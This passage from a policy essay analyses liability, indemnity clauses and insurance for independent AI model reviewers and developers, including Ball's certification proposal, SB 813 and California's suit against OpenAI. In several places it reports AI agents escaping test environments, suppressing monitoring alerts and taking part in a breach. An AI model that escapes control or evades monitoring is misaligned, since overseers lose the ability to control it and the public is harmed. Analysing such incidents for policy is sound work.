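A reviewer's professional liability policy, however large, may not cover the claim most likely to succeed against her. These policies cover mistakes in expert work but often exclude bodily injury, because insurers expect customers to buy separate cover for it. Yet a family suing over a patient's injury has a better chance in court than a bank suing over lost money. Some insurers have also begun to exclude losses connected with AI.

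Many of these policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. An evaluator that approves a model in 2027, closes in 2028 and faces a lawsuit in 2029 would have no cover unless it bought an extension before closing. Defence costs often come out of the same limit as damages, so spending $4 million on lawyers would leave $16 million of a $20 million limit.

Insurers generally won't pay for deliberate harm, and California law forbids them from doing so. They often cover gross negligence unless the policy excludes it, so insurance can still cover a review body after a finding of gross negligence ends its indemnity.

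An insurer can also act as a check on an evaluator by refusing to cover it, or charging it more, if it skips basic tests. But this works only if the evaluator can be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, argue that AI companies that could not be held liable would have no reason to insure against the harm they cause, and that compulsory policies would no longer reflect the risk. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator with immunity.

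Anyone assessing a particular evaluator should ask for its indemnity clause, the exclusions in its insurance policy and its latest accounts. American nonprofits must make their annual tax returns public but have no general duty to publish their insurance policies. The returns show roughly how much a nonprofit could pay towards a claim from its own funds.

### Who bears the $50 million?

Suppose a model causes $500 million of harm to outsiders. A court finds both the developer and a nonprofit reviewer at fault, attributing 90 percent of the harm to the developer and 10 percent to the reviewer. The reviewer's share is $50 million, but the reviewer has only $20 million of insurance and $5 million of reserves.

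The table assumes several liability, so each defendant owes only its own share. It also assumes that the policy covers the claim, legal costs don't reduce the limit, and the developer is solvent. Where the developer's indemnity applies, it pays before the insurance does.

| Arrangement | Insurer pays | Reviewer pays | Developer pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $20 million | $5 million | $0 | $25 million |
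| Developer indemnity | $0 | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 million cap that binds only the developer | $20 million | $5 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Developer indemnity, but the court finds gross negligence | $20 million | $5 million | $0 | $25 million |

The cap would protect the reviewer if the developer sued her for its own losses, such as sales it missed after withdrawing the model, but it doesn't affect the victims.

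In the last row, the developer's indemnity no longer applies, but the insurance still does. If the policy also excluded gross negligence, the victims would get only the $5 million of reserves, leaving $45 million unpaid. If the parties settled before the court made a finding, the developer would still have to pay under the trial sponsors' model clause, because that clause ends the indemnity only after a finding by a judge or jury.

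Under the layered arrangement, the nonprofit would pay $250,000, the insurer $20 million and the developer the remaining $29.75 million. The victims would be compensated in full, and the nonprofit would survive.

Joint liability would change the result because the victims could collect the full $500 million from either defendant. They would presumably choose the developer, which could then ask the reviewer to contribute her $50 million share. The developer would recover at most $25 million without a cap or an indemnity. A $1 million cap that expressly covers contribution claims would reduce its recovery to $1 million.

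If the developer went bankrupt, the victims could pursue the reviewer for the whole $500 million. They would get only $25 million from this nonprofit, but a firm the size of Accenture could pay ten times its share of the blame. The rules vary by state. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but liable for pain and suffering only in proportion to their fault.

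### Protection that binds outsiders

The FRONTIER Act would give independent verification organizations (IVOs) immunity that stops victims from suing them over most careless approvals. By contrast, a US law covering medicine mainly protects reviewers who object.

In the early 1980s, the surgeon Timothy Patrick faced losing his privileges at the only hospital in Astoria, Oregon, after doctors from a rival practice helped review his work. He sued them under competition law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled. The Supreme Court upheld his victory in 1988. While the case was pending, Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 because it worried that such suits would scare doctors out of reporting dangerous colleagues.

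The Act protects hospital review committees from damages if they meet four conditions. They must reasonably believe that they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to learn the facts, give the doctor fair notice and a hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify their action. Courts presume that a committee met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. The protection doesn't extend to civil rights claims.

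Lawmakers could adapt this to protect a reviewer who wrongly objects to a safe AI model, as long as she had looked at the evidence and given the developer a chance to reply.

Air-accident investigators have a different kind of protection. The statute in Justia's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* (2020) bars the use of any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. But a regulation published by GPO (2014), the US government's printing office, allows courts to admit the investigators' factual reports. The Board's staff may also testify about facts they found, but they must decline to give expert opinions, according to Chan Robles' *Testimony of Board Employees*, so the families of crash victims have to hire their own experts to explain what caused the crash.

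A similar law would suit investigations after AI incidents. Developers might be more willing to invite outside investigators in if lawyers couldn't read the investigators' conclusions to a jury. Victims could still use the logs and other factual findings, although paying experts to interpret them would make their cases more expensive. Only a statute or a court order can reliably keep the conclusions out of evidence, because a contract between a developer and a reviewer can't control what a victim puts before a judge.

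The EU AI Act leaves victims' claims in place and tries to ensure that someone can pay them. It requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless their member state accepts the liability or carries out the assessment itself. This insurance matters most when the manufacturer has gone out of business. After the breast implant company PIP went into liquidation in 2010, TÜV was one of the few solvent organisations that injured women could sue. But the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of cover, and a policy adequate for one faulty product could be far too small for an accident affecting a whole country.

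### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

A researcher who tests a public chatbot without the developer's invitation has no contract in which to negotiate any of this. She may even break the developer's terms of service by trying to make the model misbehave. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, propose that developers make two voluntary promises:

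- a legal safe harbour, under which the company won't sue over good-faith safety research
- a technical safe harbour, under which it won't suspend or restrict the researcher's account for doing that research

Both would apply only to researchers who obey the law and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The legal promise would mainly limit the company's use of two American laws, one against computer hacking and one against bypassing copyright protection.

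By the time Stanford HAI published *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter supporting the idea. The brief reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Some had offered partial protection. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

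Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that discretion can withdraw its promise after reading an embarrassing result, so the promise gives the researcher little protection. Someone independent should make that decision.

A safe harbour of this kind binds only the company that offers it. If a researcher publishes a method for defeating a model's safeguards and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, a developer's promise not to sue the researcher would not stop the hospital from suing her.

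An embedded evaluator should ask for the same promise in her contract. It would fill the gap in the trial sponsors' model clause, which does not cover a committee member against claims by the sponsor. The developer would reasonably want to keep its right to sue over a deliberate leak or a breach of the agreed redaction process.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Some contracts instead require the reviewer to indemnify the developer. Fleming and colleagues oppose such terms for trial monitors. They observe that companies often send prospective monitors a standard outsourcing contract that fits the work badly, and an AI developer's purchasing department might easily do the same. In the $500 million example, a clause making the nonprofit cover all the developer's losses would add $450 million to its $50 million share. The developer's attempt to collect this could bankrupt the nonprofit,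 even though the developer would recover almost none of it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states in July 2026 that would forbid some of these clauses. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The harm must reach one of these levels:

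- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for this liability would be void. A developer could still indemnify its reviewer. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the model. A reviewer has some ability to test the model but can't fix it, and rarely earns enough to insure against the liability.

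The ban covers only liability under the bill. If an accident destroyed $500 million of property without reaching any of the other thresholds, a clause making the reviewer pay the developer's losses could still be valid. A drafter should therefore leave such clauses out of the contract, even in a state that has passed the bill.

Reviewers would mostly escape the bill's strict liability, since it applies only to frontier developers, but they would remain liable for negligence under ordinary law. The bill's definition of a developer also includes anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over matters such as evaluation or release. That probably wouldn't cover an outside reviewer with an occasional veto, but it might cover one who ran a developer's testing programme every day.

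Weil and Arnold offer a general reason for treating outsiders differently from the contracting parties. Companies with enough information can divide liability among themselves by agreement, but the people a model might injure have no part in that agreement. On that reasoning, a developer and a reviewer can reasonably cap their claims against each other, but a law that removes outsiders' claims needs much stronger justification.

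### Clauses for the mandate

The illustrative amounts below suit a small nonprofit. A volunteer panel would drop the first $250,000, and a large firm would drop the indemnity but keep the insurance and the limit on the developer's claims.

| Subject | Wording to start from |
|---|---|
| Claims by outsiders | "The developer shall indemnify the reviewer, its staff and its subcontractors against third-party claims arising from the review, above the first $250,000 and any insurance that pays." |
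| Exclusions | "This indemnity does not cover loss that a court finally finds to result from the reviewer's fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence." |
| Defence costs | "The developer shall advance reasonable defence costs within 30 days of each invoice. The reviewer shall repay them only if an exclusion applies." |
| Control of the case | "The reviewer shall choose its own lawyers. If the developer refuses a reasonable settlement, it shall pay any resulting judgment, and no exclusion applies." |
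| The developer's own claims | "The reviewer's total liability to the developer, including any claim for contribution, shall not exceed $1 million, except for fraud or wilful misconduct." |
| Promise not to sue | "The developer shall not sue over any finding the reviewer publishes in good faith and in accordance with the agreed redaction process." |
| Reverse indemnity | "Nothing in this agreement requires the reviewer to indemnify the developer." |
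| Insurance | "The reviewer shall hold $20 million of cover that includes bodily injury and AI-related loss, with defence costs outside the limit, and shall keep it for six years after its last report." |
| Developer's insolvency | "The developer shall support the indemnity with a bank guarantee of $30 million." |
| Independence | "The indemnity applies whatever the reviewer concludes, survives termination, and may be published in full." |

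The developer will probably resist the bank guarantee most, because it ties up borrowing capacity. But without one, the indemnity is likely to fail if a disaster bankrupts the developer. Insurance with those terms may also be expensive or unavailable. If so, the parties should record which losses are uninsured and agree who will bear them before the review begins. The fixed fee should include the premium, so that the reviewer doesn't have to choose between buying cover and paying for another week of tests.

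## What a favourable review does to the developer's own liability

When someone sues a developer over a harmful model, the developer will want to show the court any favourable review it has. The law could give that review no effect, treat it as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, presume reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise, or protect the developer completely.

### One claim under four rules

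Suppose a criminal opens an ordinary paid account, asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, and uses the answer to wipe $10 million worth of records. Four months earlier, a reviewer had tested the model's safeguards against hacking and found them adequate. The hospital sues the developer for negligence, arguing that a cheap filter would have blocked the criminal's requests. Assume the court accepts that the developer owed the hospital a duty of care and that the wiped records count as damage, although the developer would contest both points.

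| Effect of the review | What the developer must show | What the hospital must prove |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, since the review doesn't count | That the developer was careless and so caused the loss |
| Evidence of reasonable care | That the review was competent and covered the safeguards that failed | The same, with the review counting against it |
| Presumption of reasonable care | That a recognised body had certified the model before the attack | The same, with enough evidence to overcome the presumption |
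| Full protection | That it held a valid certificate and the law protects it from this kind of claim | That an exception applies, such as deceit or gross negligence |

A favourable review doesn't affect the developer's liability when the developer's care isn't at issue, as under the strict liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

Without a special statute, American courts would normally treat a competent, favourable review as evidence that the developer took reasonable care. A hospital suing the developer could respond that the reviewer had tested an older version of the model, or that the developer had picked her because she was lenient. The developer might also need her to testify, because the rule against hearsay can keep out a written report if its author doesn't. Her contract should specify who pays for that time.

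In California, a presumption wouldn't change who has the burden of proof, because anyone who alleges carelessness already has to prove it. But it can make it easier for the developer to end the case before trial, and that can decide whether the hospital sues at all. Suppose the case would cost $2 million to bring. With a 40 percent chance of winning $10 million, the claim is worth $4 million on average, and the hospital should sue. If the presumption cuts that chance to 15 percent, the claim is worth $1.5 million and the hospital should drop it, even if the developer was careless.

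The presumption has more effect where another rule has already moved the burden to the developer. California generally presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm that law is meant to prevent. If a certified developer broke such a law, the two presumptions would conflict, so a statute should state which one prevails.

Regulatory approval gives the makers of some medical devices full protection. In 1996 a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law barred his state-law claims against the manufacturer, Medtronic, because the FDA had approved the device. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of that type. The court had earlier allowed a patient to sue Medtronic over a pacemaker that had passed a lighter review, which took about 20 hours. Two AI evaluators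 working for two weeks put in about 160 hours, and the developer usually chooses them, so their review would be a weak basis for taking away a victim's claim.

### Dean Ball's bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed rewarding developers that accept review with full protection against one kind of claim. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted the idea of IVOs, and later advised the White House on technology policy.

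Under his scheme, a government commission would license private bodies that had technical and legal expertise and were independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that chose to join the scheme would pick one of these bodies, which would certify that the developer met its standards and audit the developer once a year. The certificate would cover the company rather than a single model, because developers update their models almost weekly.

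In return, nobody could sue the certified developer in tort (the law of compensation for wrongs such as negligence) over harm that someone else caused by misusing its models. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes its test environment and starts defrauding people, and thought few would dispute that OpenAI could be liable. The Hugging Face breach the following year was close to that example, and a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the breach.

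In the hospital's case, a customer misused the model, so the developer would produce its certificate and the hospital would lose unless it could prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer. Forgetting to install a filter probably wouldn't be enough, but switching off a working filter to save money, after a warning, might be.

A developer would lose its protection if its private body withdrew the certificate because the developer had broken the standards, or if the commission revoked the body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Revocation would end the protection of every developer that the body had certified.

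### The case for it

Ball argues that AI changes too fast for a conventional regulator. He put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year and expected a costly new capability to become about ten times cheaper within 12 months. By the time an agency finished writing a rule for today's most expensive models, far smaller companies might be building equally capable ones. A private body could revise its standards sooner, and several bodies working at once would show which approach was best.

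He also worries that a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying unrelated to safety. A profession might, for example, press the regulator to require that a licensed human check any AI work in its field. His commission could therefore investigate and could grant or revoke licences, but it would have no broad power to make rules.

The proposal also gives a developer a reason to volunteer. A company that follows every known precaution can still face a jury years later that thinks it should have done more. A certified company would accept stricter standards than ordinary negligence law imposes, but it would know in advance what it had to do. The public would benefit too, because negligence law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, while an annual audit might reveal a missing filter before a criminal starts using the system.

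### Would reviewers compete on leniency?

If developers can choose among several bodies, they may prefer the least demanding one, much as factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. Ball's main answer is revocation. A developer that picked a lenient body would risk losing its protection if the commission caught that body, so it would have some reason to prefer a strict one.

This answer depends on the commission being willing to revoke a licence. Suppose one body certifies four of the six largest developers and ignores violations at one of them. Revoking its licence would also expose the other three, which had done nothing wrong, to lawsuits, and all three would lobby against it. American prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade tax. Only four large accounting firms remained after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, and the government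 settled with KPMG instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought prosecutors feared losing another firm.

Revocation would be easier to use with a grace period, like the nine months for which EU certificates can remain valid after a notified body's designation ends. The three innocent developers could then move to a new body without losing their protection. The commission could also assign bodies to developers, but that would remove most of the competition that Ball wants.

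London's Alternative Investment Market, a stock exchange for smaller companies, already uses competing private gatekeepers. A company can list there only if it retains a "nominated adviser", which vouches that the company is suitable. In 2007 the exchange fined one adviser, Nabarro Wells, £250,000 for poor checks on companies it had brought to the market. The exchange could punish that firm without harming its clients much. An AI commission should also be able to fine a private review body, as well as close it.

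### Who would compensate the hospital?

The hospital could still sue the criminal, but he probably doesn't have $10 million, and the police may never find him. Under Ball's scheme, the hospital would bear the loss.

He replies that the law doesn't usually hold providers of general-purpose services liable for their customers' crimes. If a fraudster uses the telephone to cheat thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. An electricity company can be liable when its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the power.

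The comparison to a phone company is only partly convincing. A phone company doesn't listen to calls, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen and refuse requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If only the developer could have installed the missing filter, it makes sense to hold the developer liable for leaving it out.

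Ball suggests that a legislature could limit the protection to smaller incidents, for example, those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the law could give the developer only a presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. The limit would preserve claims after a very large attack, but the hospital would still bear its $10 million loss. If Congress adopted the scheme without such a limit and also gave IVOs the immunity in the FRONTIER Act, victims of catastrophic misuse could usually sue neither the developer nor its reviewer.

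Workers' compensation offers a fairer trade. In most American states, injured employees can't sue their employer for negligence, but they receive a payment without having to prove fault. Lawmakers who want to protect certified developers could require those developers to pay into a similar fund for victims of misuse.

### From a presumption to ordinary evidence in California

The original 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers weaker liability protection than Ball's proposal. Private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would have certified individual models. A developer sued over a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). A committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, and it went no further that year.

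The version that California enacted in September 2026 dropped the presumption. An audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is probably close to how a court would have treated a competent audit anyway. A jury can consider how good the audit was, whereas under the 2025 version the certificate alone would have created the presumption. In the hospital's case, the developer could present its favourable audit, and the hospital could show that the auditor had never tried the kind of request the criminal made.

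The wording isn't limited to favourable audits, so a claimant can also use it to introduce a critical one.

The change removed the main legal benefit of hiring an IVO, and SB 813 doesn't require a developer to hire one. A developer may still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers. Without those reasons, it has to weigh a modest advantage in court against the risk of paying for a report that its opponents will use.

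The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the IVO but not to the developer it reviews. A favourable assessment would therefore be ordinary evidence in a negligence suit against the developer. The immunity could leave the developer worse off. If the developer paid victims in full after a catastrophe that a careless IVO had failed to foresee, it probably could not recover a share from the IVO.

### When the review is adverse

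In a variation of the hospital's case, the reviewer reports in March that the model helped with 30 of 100 test requests for hacking advice, and recommends a $200,000 filter. The developer does nothing, and the criminal attacks in July. The hospital no longer needs an expert to argue that the developer should have known about the weakness, because the report proves that the developer did know and that the remedy was cheap.

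The report could also expose the developer to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a claimant can win them by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior person must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. A report that reaches the board therefore puts the company at greater risk in court than one that stays with its engineers, even though good governance requires the board to see it.

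Ford's own crash tests had this effect. They had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, and improvements costing about $15 a car would have made it much safer. After a boy named Richard Grimshaw suffered severe burns in a Pinto, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, which an appeal court upheld in 1981.

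A developer that acts on an adverse report is in a much better position. If it installs the filter in April and the criminal finds a way around it, the report becomes evidence that the developer took care.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Claimants have already started using AI companies' knowledge against them. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'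 Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the breach it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Much of the reported evidence comes from OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than outside researchers had found. The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report OpenAI published a month later, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

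The complaint also refers to outside findings. The state says in the introduction that "OpenAI and third parties" have identified similar attacks since July, but doesn't name the third parties there. It also alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, a figure that METR and Redwood published in August. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the match doesn't show that the state relied on the outside investigation.

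The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that an OpenAI spokesman defended the company by saying it had commissioned and published an independent report. The report may help OpenAI show that it responded responsibly, but it can't show much about the company's precautions before July, because the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

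A favourable safety review from before the breach might not have defeated these claims either. The state is suing over misleading statements and a danger to the public, so proof of reasonable care wouldn't necessarily be a defence. Ball's safe harbour wouldn't have applied, because it doesn't affect consumer protection laws or cover a developer's own testing.

Other claimants rely on warnings more directly. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in a separate suit that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings about ChatGPT from experts inside and outside the company. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups quote the leaders of four AI developers, and a Google DeepMind paper, on the dangers of advanced AI. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry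 might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

A company's candid response to one accident may count against it after the next. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". If OpenAI's agents escape again, a claimant will surely quote that phrase to the jury.

### Does this discourage candid reviews?

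A cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise against commissioning a report that might become a claimant's strongest evidence. The developer might then skip the review, ask only narrow questions, or request the conclusions by telephone to avoid a written record.

A developer that avoids a review can still be negligent for failing to discover a danger that a careful company would have found, so ignorance gives it little protection against paying compensation. It does give some protection against punitive damages, since a company can't consciously disregard a danger it doesn't know about. Developers are probably most tempted to stay ignorant when the possible harm is most severe.

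One response is to hire the reviewer through a law firm and claim legal privilege over the report, but a court may reject the claim. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators.

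Where privilege does hold, the public learns nothing from the review. Confidentiality also lets a developer search for a favourable review. Suppose a careful reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing a model's main weakness. A developer that secretly commissions three independent reviews then has about a 66 percent chance of getting at least one that misses it, and can show the court that review and withhold the others. Developers should therefore have to register each review with a regulator before it starts, and disclose all reviews of a model if they rely on any.

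American environmental law has tried two ways to encourage companies to audit themselves. Some states, beginning with Oregon in 1993, made companies' environmental audits privileged. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed such privileges and instead offered lower penalties. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid most of the fine. The federal approach suits AI better, because the regulator learns about the problem and injured people keep their claims.

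If the law required developers to commission reviews, they could not choose to go without them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers file their IVO's opinion on how they responded to each deficiency. Under such laws, a developer that wanted to avoid a damaging record would try to influence who reviewed it or what questions the reviewer asked, so lawmakers would need to take both decisions away from it.

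A statute could combine the duty with limited protection for the report. It could keep the reviewer's opinions and recommendations out of damages suits if the developer carried out the recommendations by a fixed deadline, say 60 days, while still letting claimants use test results and logs. In the hospital's case, the jury would hear the March recommendation if the developer had ignored it until July, but not if the developer had installed the filter by May.
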